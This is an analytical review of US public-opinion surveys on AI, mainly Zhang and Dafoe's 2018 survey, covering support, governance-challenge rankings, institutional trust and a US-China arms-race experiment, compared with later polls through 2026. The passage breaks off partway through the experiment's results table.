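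Zhang and Dafoe were puzzled that respondents were not gloomier about the distant future than the near future, since people who expect machines to take over more work over time should be. They suggest that respondents expected a disruptive decade, after which institutions would adapt. A simpler possibility is that people answered from a general feeling about machines and jobs. Each respondent saw only one time frame, so they were not prompted to compare the near future with the distant one.

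The US National Science Foundation had asked a similar question eight times between 1983 and 2003. Compared with its last survey, agreement in 2018 was 12 percentage points lower and "don't know" responses were 18 points higher, while disagreement was close to its historical level. But the older question was about "computers and factory automation", and interviewers asked it by telephone, where people may be less inclined to say they don't know. The differences therefore don't show that Americans had become more pessimistic.

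### Support in 2020

The closest later match to the support question is in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Calice, Bao and colleagues, 2020), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison. For this study, YouGov surveyed 2,700 adults in February and March 2020, using almost the same definition of AI but without the list of examples. Of those surveyed, 45% agreed with the statement "Overall, I support the use of AI", 22% disagreed and 33% did neither.

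The two surveys give no sign that support changed after 2018. The Wisconsin figure is four points higher, but that question had no "don't know" option. Excluding "don't know" answers, support in 2018 was also 45%, with 24% opposed. The questions still differ, since one was about developing AI and the other about using it.

The social divides were similar too. In 2020, 58% of college graduates supported the use of AI, compared with 35% of people with a high school education or less. Support was 62% among people with incomes above $100,000 and 38% among those with incomes below $30,000. But both surveys used YouGov's panel, so they may share errors.

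The Wisconsin survey also shows that support for AI and caution about it can go together. Overall, 69% of respondents expected AI to have unintended consequences. College graduates were more supportive of AI than the least educated respondents, but also more likely to expect such consequences (82% compared with 57%).

### Careful management in 2023

GovAI repeated the careful-management question in January and February 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Preliminary Survey Results*, Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues report that 91% of 4,000 Americans agreed that AI requires careful management, as did 92% of 9,350 people in ten European countries. They report an eight-point increase among Americans since 2018. The increase is about seven points if the 2018 figure includes only people who read the statement about AI alone, which is the version everyone read in 2023. Either increase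 is larger than sampling error would explain.

Much of the increase seems to come from people forming an opinion, as the share of Americans who didn't know fell by six points. More strikingly, among those who read the AI version, the share who totally agreed rose from 54% in 2018 to 71% in 2023.

Dreksler and colleagues concede in a footnote that the question "invites consent", but argue that this can't explain a change over time if the wording stays the same. That argument is fair for the American comparison, which also used the same polling firm. But the 2023 analysis left out people who had failed both of its attention checks, while the 2018 analysis kept even the fastest respondents. Careless respondents may be more likely to answer "I don't know", so removing them could account for some of the change.

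The European comparison is weaker. The share who totally agreed rose from 53% in 2017 to 68% in 2023, but the earlier poll asked about robots as well as AI, covered the whole EU and used interviewers, while the later one was online and included Britain, which had by then left the EU.

Although 91% agreed that AI should be carefully managed, support for a regulator was lower, and a question about a specific agency drew substantial opposition. In January 2023, the month the new fieldwork began, Monmouth University asked Americans about a federal agency for AI similar to the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. It found 55% in favour and 41% against. Another survey that April put support for a similar agency at 70%, including people who only leaned towards it, so the result also depends on the wording.

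### Growing concern

Support for AI and concern about it are also different measures, and one can rise without the other falling. The clearest change in concern appears in polls by the Pew Research Center, which asked whether increased use of AI made people more excited or more concerned. Between December 2022 and August 2023, the share who were more concerned rose from 38% to 52%, while the share who were more excited fell from 15% to 10%.

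Other polls that repeated their own questions do not all show the same trend. Dreksler and colleagues collected several in their 2025 review:

- **Ipsos:** 63% of Americans said in 2023 that AI products and services made them nervous, 11 points more than in December 2021.
- **Monmouth University:** only 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm in January 2023, but opinion had hardly changed since 2015.
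- **World Risk Poll:** the share of North Americans who expected AI mostly to harm people in their country fell from 47% in 2019 to 34% in 2021. The share who expected it mostly to help also fell, from 41% to 33%, as more people gave no opinion.

Timing may explain some of the disagreement, since the World Risk Poll figures end before ChatGPT's release and the Pew figures begin just after it. The questions also differ, and people can be nervous about a product and still expect it to do more good than harm. Dreksler and colleagues conclude that the evidence on the overall trend is mixed, although Americans may lean towards concern.

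A YouGov survey in March 2024 also found Americans more concerned than optimistic about advances in AI. Asked how they felt, 54% chose "cautious" and 49% "concerned", while 19% chose "excited" and 19% "hopeful". Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* reaches the same overall conclusion. It draws on the same database as the 2025 review, which covers surveys from 2014 to 2023, so it doesn't add a newer measurement.

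## The thirteen AI governance challenges and how they were ranked

The 13 "governance challenges" were more specific than the careful-management statement, which covered AI as a whole. Each had a title and a short description. Every respondent read five of them, one at a time and in random order, and rated how likely each was to affect many people within ten years, in the United States and worldwide, and how important it was to manage carefully.

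Respondents gave each likelihood by choosing one of seven ranges. Zhang and Dafoe counted each range as its midpoint, so a "60–80% chance" became 70%. They scored importance from 0 ("not at all important") to 3 ("very important"). These are the results, with the likelihoods for the United States:

| Challenge | Main worry or aim in the description | Likelihood | Importance | "Very important" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
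| Surveillance | Governments, companies and employers watching people | 69% | 2.56 | 59% |
| Data privacy | Misuse of the personal data that trains AI | 67% | 2.62 | 64% |
| Digital manipulation | Fake and harmful content online | 69% | 2.53 | 58% |
| Cyber attacks | Data theft, attacks on power grids and hospitals | 66% | 2.59 | 62% |
| Autonomous vehicles | Danger to passengers and other road users | 62% | 2.56 | 59% |
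| Technological unemployment | A good standard of living for those who lose their jobs | 62% | 2.50 | 54% |
| Value alignment | AI acting against its users' values | 60% | 2.55 | 56% |
| Disease diagnosis | Wrong or unexplained diagnoses | 60% | 2.52 | 56% |
| US-China arms race | A rush to deploy military AI that nobody fully controls | 60% | 2.52 | 56% |
| Hiring bias | Discrimination against job applicants | 60% | 2.54 | 57% |
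| Autonomous weapons | Robots that attack without human control | 55% | 2.58 | 58% |
| Criminal justice bias | Discrimination in sentencing and parole | 56% | 2.53 | 56% |
| Critical AI systems failure | Accidents that kill at least a tenth of humanity | 55% | 2.47 | 53% |

### What put surveillance first

Zhang and Dafoe ranked the challenges by multiplying each one's likelihood by its importance, and the table follows that order. Surveillance scores 0.69 × 2.56 = 1.77, and critical AI systems failure scores 0.55 × 2.47 = 1.36.

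Likelihood accounts for most of the difference between these scores. The highest likelihood is 26% above the lowest, while the highest importance rating is only 6% above the lowest. Ranking by importance alone would move autonomous weapons from eleventh to third and digital manipulation from third to joint eighth. But the importance ratings are too close together to rank reliably. Each has a sampling error of about ±0.05 points, and nine of the 13 lie between 2.50 and 2.56.

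The challenges fall into rough groups by likelihood. Surveillance, data privacy, digital manipulation and cyber attacks are about seven points above a middle group of six challenges. Criminal justice bias and critical systems failures are about five points below the middle group, and in the American figures autonomous weapons belong with them. The differences within the leading group could be due to sampling error. Zhang and Dafoe note that the media had widely covered all four leading problems around the time of the survey. People may have judged likelihood partly by what they had recently heard about.

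Recoding the don't-know answers also narrowed the gaps between the challenges. Roughly one person in seven gave no estimate of likelihood, and the published averages match a calculation that assigns these people the average for all 13 challenges. Excluding them would put surveillance about 16 points ahead of systems failures instead of 14.

Respondents thought most of the challenges slightly more likely to affect many people around the world than many people in the United States, typically by two or three percentage points. The world figure should be at least as high, because a problem that affects many Americans also affects many people in the world, so the gap doesn't show that Americans felt safer than other people. Only autonomous weapons stood out, at 62% for the world and 55% for the United States, a gap of 7.6 points before rounding. Respondents may have expected such weapons to kill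 people mainly in wars abroad.

### Why everything came out as important

More than half of the respondents called each of the 13 challenges "very important", and between 6% and 11% called each one "not too important" or "not at all important". The design of the questions made high ratings likely. Every description included a possible harm, and none mentioned any downside to preventing it. Each respondent also rated five challenges one at a time, and could call all of them "very important" without having to choose among them.

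Mentioning a downside does not always reduce support. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of Americans wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". But slower development may not seem like much of a sacrifice to people already wary of AI. Questions that mentioned a tax, a higher price or a delayed medical treatment would be a harder test of support, and the 2018 survey included no such questions.

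The titles also mixed problems with policies. "Protect data privacy" is a goal almost anyone can share, whereas "Ban the use of lethal autonomous weapons" and "Guarantee a good standard of living for those who lose their jobs to automation" are proposals people may reject. Someone who feared mass unemployment but opposed a government guarantee had no clear way to answer. This may be one reason technological unemployment received the second-lowest importance rating. The likelihood question, about whether "this AI governance challenge" would affect many people, also makes more sense for a danger than for a ban.

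The description of AI in criminal justice had a smaller flaw. Apparently because of a copying error, respondents read that AI could make less biased "hiring decisions" than humans, although the subject was sentencing and parole.

### The failure that could kill a tenth of humanity

Respondents gave "critical AI systems failure" the lowest importance rating, 2.47, although it had by far the worst outcome. They read that accidents in military systems or infrastructure "could cause 10 percent or more of all humans to die", which would have meant more than 700 million people in 2018. "Value alignment" was rated higher, at 2.55, with a description that AI systems might unintentionally act against their users' values, "such as physically harming people".

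A disaster on that scale would matter more if it happened, so Zhang and Dafoe infer that respondents gave it less weight because they thought it unlikely. They recommend reading all the importance ratings this way, and suggest that the same may apply to the survey's ratings of global risks. If they are right, their ranking counts likelihood twice, once in the importance rating and again when they multiply importance by likelihood.

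The likelihoods that respondents gave do not fit this explanation well. They put the chance that systems failures would affect many Americans at 55%, against 60% for value alignment. If importance were simply likelihood multiplied by severity, systems failures would rate lower only if the death of a tenth of humanity were less than 1.1 times as bad as the harm from misaligned AI. The explanation could still hold if respondents had different events in mind. They may have given 55% as the chance of some serious failure in, say, a power grid, while thinking mass death far less likely, but the survey did not measure that second probability. The explanation also has trouble accounting for autonomous weapons, which respondents thought only as likely as systems failures to affect many Americans but rated third for importance.

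The rival explanation is that the two descriptions differ in more than severity. The title for value alignment is about making AI "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values", which is hard to call unimportant. The title for systems failures is narrower and more technical, and some readers may have found a death toll of 10% so extreme that they took the description less seriously. The answer scale also stopped at 3, so someone who thought both problems very important had to give them the same score, even if one seemed much worse. More than half of the people who rated each problem gave it a 3.

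The 0.08-point gap is about as large as the margin of error for comparing two challenges, and Zhang and Dafoe picked it out from 78 possible pairs, so it is weak evidence that people cared less about the catastrophe. The ceiling explains most of why people did not rate it much higher, without any assumption about how they weigh probabilities. It doesn't explain why 11% called systems failures unimportant, compared with 8% for value alignment. That difference could come from doubts about the scenario, from its wording or from chance.

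Researchers could separate these explanations by giving random groups the same description with different death tolls, such as a thousand people, a million people or a tenth of humanity, and asking each group how likely that exact outcome was. Zhang and Dafoe varied the wording in other parts of the survey, but every respondent who saw a given challenge read the same text.

### Who was more concerned

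Importance ratings varied far more by age than by challenge. According to Zhang and Dafoe, 85% of Americans aged 73 and over called the challenges "very important", compared with 40% of those under 38. In a regression controlling for other characteristics, the oldest group's importance rating was 0.44 points higher than the youngest group's, about three times the gap between the highest- and lowest-rated of the 13 challenges. The rating from people aged 54 to 72 was 0.35 points higher than the youngest group's. The regression allows these age differences to vary by challenge, so the two estimates most likely apply only to hiring bias, the baseline challenge. The raw percentages show the same age pattern for nearly all of the challenges.

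Zhang and Dafoe suggest that greater concern may explain why older people were less supportive of developing AI. That is plausible for age, but in other groups greater concern did not always go with lower support. Women were less supportive than men, yet the regression shows no difference in concern between them. College graduates were more supportive than people with a high school education or less, but gave slightly higher importance ratings.

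People with degrees in computer science or engineering were less concerned, by 0.35 points. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that this could explain why such people were more supportive of AI. But in their regressions, a degree was associated with lower concern and not with support, while broader computing experience was associated with support and not with concern. The estimate for degrees is also based on only 195 people, about 75 of whom rated each challenge.

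Younger Americans may have become more worried about AI since 2018. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) describes their growing concern, especially about jobs. Gallup (2026) reports that the share of adults under 30 who don't trust businesses at all to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41% in a year. Neither pollster repeated the 2018 questions, so their results can't show whether the 2018 age gap has closed.

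### What Americans put first in 2025 and 2026

Job losses now lead many lists of concerns about AI. The AI company Anthropic had YouGov survey 51,993 people aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Respondents saw 20 possible harms from AI, marked those that concerned them personally and rated how worried they were. Anthropic (2026) reports that 64% worried about job losses, 56% about people becoming unable to think for themselves and 52% about misinformation. Each of the other 17 harms worried fewer than half of respondents. The results varied much more from harm to harm than in 2018, probably because people could leave a harm unmarked.

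People also worry most about jobs when they aren't given a list to choose from. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* collected concerns in respondents' own words, and the main themes were job losses, followed by misinformation and the erosion of truth. In June 2026, 71% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next two decades, up from 64% in 2024. Dreksler and colleagues' 2025 review described automation as one of the most prominent perceived risks, though not yet "an overwhelming concern".

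How much opinion has changed since 2018 is less clear. Technological unemployment ranked near the bottom for importance then, but respondents were rating how important it was to guarantee a good standard of living, and the survey's separate question about jobs found about twice as many pessimists as optimists. Privacy, rated most important in 2018, still comes first in some polls. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll in which 63% of voters said AI hurts privacy and 56% said it hurts job creation. When Anthropic asked where the government should take action on AI, privacy led with 56%, ahead of child safety with 52%. That question resembles the 2018 one, which was about management by governments and companies, more than a question about personal fears does.

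People still broadly agree when they rate priorities separately. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. Eight in ten said the government should make it a priority to protect workers and keep AI under human control. Democrats and Republicans largely agreed on both, but were further apart on limiting environmental harm and competing with other countries.

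Questions that force a choice separate people's priorities more clearly, but the results depend on the answers offered. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* cites a poll that asked people for their single biggest concern. Higher electricity costs came first at 29%, followed by blackouts at 24% and job losses at 21%. Respondents in 2018 could not have ranked electricity first because it was not among the 13 challenges.

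Forced choices can also change how the same list of items is ranked. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth when the experts chose their top three concerns, but twentieth when they rated severity. Part of that difference may come from who answered, since experts rated severity only in their own fields but could choose their top concerns from all 24 risks.

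In the Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026, 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing so on their own. Many of the first group must also fear advanced AI itself, because 73% of all respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future systems could threaten human survival. The greater concern about misuse resembles the 2018 ranking, in which surveillance, digital manipulation and cyber attacks all ranked above value alignment and critical systems failures.

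## Whom Americans trusted to develop and to manage AI

Respondents wanted companies and governments to manage all 13 challenges carefully, but that doesn't show whether they thought these organisations could do so. In two separate questions, Zhang and Dafoe asked how much confidence people had in various organisations "to develop AI in the best interests of the public" and to "manage the development and use of AI" in the public's best interests. Developing AI means building it, but managing it could mean anything from passing laws to writing a company's internal rules, and the questionnaire did not specify which.

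Respondents could choose a great deal of confidence (scored 3), a fair amount (2), not too much (1), no confidence (0) or "I don't know". "Confidence" here concerns whose interests an organisation would serve, so someone could think Facebook very good at building AI and still have no confidence that the public would benefit. In the conference paper, Zhang and Dafoe acknowledge that they measured only this part of trust, and suggest that later studies examine competence, transparency and honesty.

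Respondents may not have separated trust in an institution's motives from trust in its competence. A low rating for the federal government could come from doubts about its motives or from a belief that officials don't understand the technology. These problems call for different remedies, and readers can't tell from the ratings which one respondents had in mind.

### The ratings

The table shows the share of respondents with a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in each organisation, calculated from the report's appendix. A dash means the organisation was not on that list.

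| Organisation | Develop AI | Don't know | Manage AI | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University researchers | 50% | 15% | – | – |
| US military | 49% | 12% | – | – |
| "Tech companies" | 44% | 12% | 42% | 13% |
| Microsoft | 44% | 11% | 38% | 15% |
| Intergovernmental research bodies (e.g. CERN) | 41% | 19% | 37% | 18% |
| Amazon | 40% | 12% | 35% | 15% |
| Non-profit AI research body (e.g. OpenAI) | 40% | 23% | – | – |
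| Google | 39% | 13% | 33% | 14% |
| National Security Agency | 38% | 13% | – | – |
| Apple | 37% | 14% | 33% | 14% |
| FBI | 35% | 12% | – | – |
| CIA | 35% | 13% | – | – |
| NATO | 30% | 21% | – | – |
| US civilian government | 30% | 14% | – | – |
| Facebook | 19% | 13% | 21% | 13% |
| Partnership on AI | – | – | 39% | 19% |
| Scientific associations (e.g. AAAI) | – | – | 38% | 21% |
| United Nations | – | – | 29% | 13% |
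| International organisations (e.g. UN, EU) | – | – | 28% | 15% |
| US federal government | – | – | 27% | 13% |
| US state governments | – | – | 27% | 12% |

CERN is the European particle physics laboratory, the AAAI is an association of AI scientists, and the Partnership on AI brings together technology companies, academics and civil society groups. Zhang and Dafoe's text puts trust in technology companies to manage AI at 41% and trust in the federal government at 26%, while the appendix gives 41.8% and 27.1%. Dropping the decimals from each answer's percentage before adding gives the figures in the text.

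University researchers were the only group trusted by at least half of respondents, at 50.2%. Their lead over the military was well within sampling error. Most of the organisations between 35% and 44% can't be reliably ranked either, because the sampling error on the gap between two of them is about five points.

Of the seven organisations on both lists, all but Facebook got lower ratings for managing AI than for developing it, by about three to six points. Most of these gaps could individually be due to chance, but the pattern makes sense if people find it easier to believe that an organisation such as Microsoft will make something useful than that it will police the result.

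The ratings of the lesser-known bodies need some care because respondents could hover over a name to read a short description, and some descriptions were flattering. OpenAI's said that it "seeks to develop safe AI", and the AAAI's mentioned "responsible use of AI". Google and Amazon had no such description. OpenAI was also still a non-profit in June 2018 and announced its move to a "capped-profit" structure nine months later, so the 40% does not measure trust in the company that later released ChatGPT.

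CERN was on the lists because some policy researchers had proposed a politically neutral AI laboratory modeled on it to reduce the dangers of competition between states. In the survey, 37% of respondents had confidence in such a body to manage AI. This is an early measure of support for the proposal, although one in five had no opinion and the question did not describe the proposal.

### Did Americans prefer companies to government?

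Zhang and Dafoe conclude that Americans trust technology companies and non-governmental organisations more than the government to manage AI. The survey results support this, with a gap of 15 points between "tech companies" and the federal government, well beyond sampling error. But several features of the questions make the preference look larger and more general than it probably was.

Respondents trusted "tech companies" more than any company the survey named. Trust in the five named firms to manage AI averaged 32%, five points above the federal government, while "tech companies" led the government by 15 points. Without Facebook, the average is 35%. Google and Apple each led the government by only about six points, which is close to the smallest difference the survey can detect after allowing for weighting. Perhaps the general phrase made respondents think of the industry's useful products,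 while a company's name reminded them of its scandals. The lower figures seem the better guide, because any real arrangement would put particular firms in charge of AI.

More people expressed confidence in technology companies than in scientific bodies to manage AI, but this is because more people answered "don't know" about the scientific bodies. Among people who gave an opinion, 48% had confidence in technology companies, 48% in the Partnership on AI and 48% in scientific associations like the AAAI. The federal government's figure rises only to 31% when "don't know" answers are excluded, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain its low rating.

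The results also depend on which organisations the survey listed. Respondents trusted the military, which is part of the government, more than any listed company to develop AI. The military was not on the "manage" list, because Zhang and Dafoe thought some organisations unsuited to one question or the other. That list also did not include any specialist regulator, such as the agencies that approve medicines or certify aircraft. "U.S. federal government" covers Congress, the president and the rest of the government, and people who dislike politicians may feel differently about an agency staffed by engineers.

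Few respondents had strong confidence in any institution, either. Only 8% had a great deal of confidence in technology companies to manage AI, compared with 7% for the federal government. Almost the whole gap between the two came from respondents who had "a fair amount" of confidence, which 34% chose for companies and 20% for the government. Respondents rated each institution separately. Those who rated companies higher than the government indicated that companies seemed more likely to act in the public interest, but not that companies should regulate themselves.

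Other polling from the time makes it unlikely that the survey's answers reflected support for self-regulation. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, which Zhang and Dafoe cite, fewer than a third of Americans thought technology companies did what was right most of the time or just about always, and more than half thought they had too much power over the economy. Aghion, Algan and colleagues (2010) reported that people who distrust others tend to want more government regulation, even where they think the government is corrupt. Pitlik and Kouba (2015) qualified this finding, reporting that people prefer regulation when they trust the government more than they trust major companies. By that rule, the 2018 ratings would predict weak demand for regulating AI, but polls from 2026 contradict this.

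### Facebook

Respondents trusted Facebook least both to develop and to manage AI. As a developer, it was 11 points below the next-lowest organisation, and 41% of respondents had no confidence in it at all, compared with 27% for the FBI, the next-highest share. Its position as a manager was less extreme. Zhang and Dafoe write that people rated it much lower than any other organisation, but its 21% is only about five points below the figure for state governments.

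Given the timing, an obvious possible explanation is the scandal over the leak of Facebook users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The company announced its closure on 2 May 2018, five weeks before the fieldwork began.

The scandal can't fully explain Facebook's low ratings, though. Zhang and Dafoe point out in the conference paper that respondents to the July 2017 pilot, eight months before the scandal became a major story, already had substantially less confidence in Facebook than in other organisations, both to develop AI and to regulate it. But the pilot's respondents came from Mechanical Turk rather than YouGov's panel, so comparing the two sets of ratings isn't a reliable way to measure the scandal's effect. Facebook would probably have come last in June 2018 even without the scandal, but it is unclear by how much.

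Facebook's rating mostly reflected opinions of the company rather than of AI. Other polls in 2017 and 2018 found that Americans trusted it least of the large technology firms, particularly with personal data. The same is probably true of the most trusted organisations, since Americans had long had more confidence in scientists and the military than in elected officials. When asked about an unfamiliar technology, people seem to have relied on what they already thought of the organisations.

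### Does trust predict support for AI?

In an exploratory analysis, Zhang and Dafoe found no link between trusting the developers of AI and supporting its development. They contrast this with genetically modified food and nanotechnology, where confidence in institutions had shaped attitudes. But the published tables suggest that their regression did not test for such a link.

The outcome was support for developing AI, from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support). Zhang and Dafoe sorted the organisations into four types: US government, international, corporate and others, the last being universities, non-profits and similar bodies. "Others" served as the reference group. Each of the 2,000 respondents had rated five organisations, which gave 10,000 observations for each of the two questions. These are the coefficients, with standard errors in brackets:

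| Type of organisation | Confidence to develop AI | Confidence to manage AI |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate | −0.02 (0.03) | −0.03 (0.02) |
| International | −0.01 (0.03) | 0.02 (0.03) |
| US government | −0.01 (0.03) | 0.02 (0.03) |

None of the estimates differs detectably from zero. The notes under the tables give the model 79 degrees of freedom, which is the number of terms besides the intercept. Three indicators for the type of organisation, 19 demographic variables and the 57 products of the two (3 × 19) account for all 79. Oddly, this leaves no term for the confidence that respondents expressed.

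Another regression in the same paper supports this reading. To predict how important people found the governance challenges, Zhang and Dafoe used 12 indicators for the challenges, the same 19 demographic variables and, by their description, the interactions between them. That makes 12 + 19 + (12 × 19) = 259 terms, which matches the printed figure. The trust regression has the same structure, with types of organisation in place of challenges.

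Three confidence scores, one for each type, would also total 79, but the "others" would then need their own score and could not serve as a reference group.

If the three variables record only the type of organisation being rated, the analysis was bound to find no relationship with support for AI, except by chance. A respondent who strongly supports AI and rated Google, Apple, the CIA, NATO and university researchers would contribute five rows, each with a support score of 2, and two of them would be labelled "corporate". Those scores and labels would be the same whether she gave Google a 3 or a 0. Because the software picked the organisations at random, enthusiasts and opponents of AI were equally likely to get companies, so average support should be the same in the corporate rows as in the others.

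This is an inference from the printed tables, not from the code. The replication files that the Center for the Governance of AI made public are for the January 2019 report, not the conference paper. A proper test would compare each person's confidence ratings with their support for AI, and the survey data include both. It would also have to account for people rating different organisations, since someone assigned Facebook and the CIA would look less trusting than someone assigned universities and CERN.

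The survey does not show whether AI differs from genetically modified food or nanotechnology in this respect, and no one has yet run the test that could.

### How machine-learning researchers answered

For some of the same organisations, experts' ratings were almost the reverse of the public's. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 524 machine-learning researchers, which Baobao Zhang and Dafoe ran with four co-authors between 16 September and 13 October 2019. They emailed 3,030 people who had published at either of two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 17% answered at least part of the questionnaire. The team offered a $250 gift card to one in every ten respondents, chosen by lottery. Men made up 91% of respondents, close to their share of non-respondents, and academics were somewhat overrepresented.

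Researchers answered a slightly different question from the public. They had to suppose that each organisation was "in a position to strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI", and then say how much they trusted it to do so in the public's best interests. This wording combines developing AI with managing it, and assumes that the organisation has the power to act. The scale again ran from 0 to 3.

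The averages below come from the preprint by Zhang and colleagues. The public's two ratings are listed separately because some of the published combined averages, such as Facebook's 0.78, fall outside the range of the two ratings they combine.

| Organisation | Researchers | Public: develop | Public: manage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific associations (e.g. AAAI) | 2.12 | – | 1.35 |
| Intergovernmental research bodies (e.g. CERN) | 2.08 | 1.42 | 1.27 |
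| Partnership on AI | 1.89 | – | 1.35 |
| United Nations | 1.74 | – | 1.06 |
| Microsoft | 1.43 | 1.40 | 1.24 |
| Google | 1.35 | 1.34 | 1.20 |
| Apple | 1.05 | 1.29 | 1.20 |
| US government | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| Amazon | 0.88 | 1.33 | 1.24 |
| US military | 0.73 | 1.56 | – |
| Facebook | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The public and researchers disagree most about the military, which ties for most trusted among the public but ranks near the bottom among researchers. The researchers' figure comes from only 56 people, all working in the United States, but the gap of 0.83 points is much larger than that figure's margin of error, about 0.2 points.

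The public's trust in the military to develop AI probably owes much to the military's general standing. In a 2019 poll that Zhang and colleagues cite, 83% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in the military to act in the public's interest. In 2018, only 49% had said the same about its development of AI, so even the public seems to have trusted the military less on AI.

In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, the company's work on image recognition for the Department of Defense, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Among the researchers surveyed, 59% supported that decision and 9% opposed it. Their opposition to military work depended on the type of work. While 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. If their own organisation decided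 to work on such weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign.

The two groups also disagreed about international bodies. Researchers gave the UN 1.74, while the public gave it 1.06. Researchers who worked in the United States rated the UN just as highly, at 1.77, so the gap isn't explained by the many researchers who live elsewhere. Researchers also rated scientific associations highly, which is less surprising because these are their own professional bodies.

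Researchers and the public both rated Facebook lowest among the American companies in their surveys, but they agreed on little else about the companies. Researchers rated Microsoft and Amazon very differently, while the public rated them almost the same.

The researchers also answered other questions from the 2018 survey. They and the public both put data privacy, surveillance and the safety of self-driving vehicles among the five most important challenges. But researchers rated the importance of the risks of US-China competition at 1.77, far below the public's 2.52. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the wording partly explains the gap, since a researcher could take the risk seriously and still doubt that "careful management" by companies and governments would reduce it. Critical systems failures, which the public had rated lowest, were among the researchers' top three. 68% of the researchers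 wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority, and 59% agreed that institutions should discuss the ethics of work before publishing it.

### Trust and oversight in 2025 and 2026

In a newer survey, 2,000 adults had to choose a single organisation instead of rating several. They were drawn from the American Life Panel, run by the research organisation RAND, and answered in March and April 2025. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), who all work at RAND, presented the survey in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* at the second conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

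When asked how important it was that a responsible body monitor the most capable AI systems, 78% of respondents gave a rating of at least 6 out of 10, and 48% gave a 10. They then chose whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight or "none of the above".

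"None of the above" was the most common answer. Among respondents who chose a substantive option, more than half picked one of the two kinds of partnership, followed by private firms and the US government. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion. It could equally mean that respondents thought none of these bodies deserved trust, which is quite plausible given the 2018 ratings. If many people meant it that way, the main finding is more a lack of confidence in anyone than a preference for partnerships.

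The result is striking because the same people cared about national advantage. On a 10-point scale, 72% rated the importance of the United States leading the world in AI at 6 or higher, and 72% rated their concern about China leading at 6 or higher. Sargent and colleagues used a regression to relate these views to the choice of organisation. Each extra point in the rated importance of monitoring was associated with about 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above", and about 9% lower odds of choosing private firms. Each extra point of concern about China was associated with 14% higher odds of choosing the US government and 11% higher odds of choosing private firms, but had no detectable relation to choosing a multinational partnership.

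From this they conclude that even people who see AI as a national contest become more favourable to multinational governance as they care more about monitoring. Their model doesn't test that, because it estimates one average relationship for everybody, with no term that lets the effect of caring about monitoring differ between people who worry about China and people who don't.

The survey is some evidence that Americans would accept international oversight, but the option of a "multinational partnership" was vague. It might mean a treaty body with inspectors, a laboratory like CERN or a consortium of companies, and to "manage and operate" AI means to run it, not to regulate those who do. The 2018 ratings suggest that the form of the partnership matters a good deal. Confidence in a CERN-like body to manage AI was 37%, while confidence in the UN was 29%, no higher than for the federal government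 within the margin of error. Both surveys are consistent with a public that likes the idea of experts and several parties working together but is less favourable to any body it associates with politics.

People have wanted the government to act on AI despite distrusting it. In June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 68% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8% thought it had done too much. Among Democrats, 80% said "too little", as did 58% of Republicans. Distrust of government does not imply trust in business either, since young adults in Gallup's polls have grown more distrustful of companies.

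Confidence ratings are also a poor guide to which level of government people want in charge. In 2018 the federal government and the states had the same confidence rating, 27%. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in February and March 2026 which should lead AI regulation, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states, and a third weren't sure. More Democrats (57%) than Republicans (47%) chose the federal government, although a Republican was president.

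## The experiment on a US-China AI arms race

Zhang and Dafoe included a US-China arms race among the 13 governance challenges and also ran a survey experiment on it. They tested whether a short argument could change people's views on racing China in military AI or cooperating with it.

### Four versions of a news article

All 2,000 respondents read the same opening to a "short news article". It told them that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command. The software then assigned each person at random to one of four groups:

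- **Control:** no further text.
- **Nationalist:** some military and industry leaders want the government to invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China. A leaked memo by a senior National Security Council official compares China's plans to the Manhattan Project.
- **War risks:** the two countries may rush to deploy military AI that they don't understand or can't control, with catastrophic accidents as a result. Elon Musk warns that competition over AI is the most likely cause of a third world war.
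- **Common humanity:** the same warning about accidents, word for word, but followed by Stephen Hawking. AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization, Hawking warns, yet with proper management researchers can create AI "for the good of the world".

Everyone then rated two statements, in random order. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the arms race". The other was that it should "work hard to cooperate with China" to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. The examples of cooperation were common safety standards and joint work between research labs.

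The table gives the share who agreed with each statement and the average score on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The shares come from the appendix of Zhang and Dafoe, and the averages are calculated from the figures there.

| Text | People | Invest: agree | Invest: average | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 510 | 49% | 0.61 | 49% | 0.55 |
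| Nationalist | 505 | 48% | 0.54 | 46% | 0.46 |
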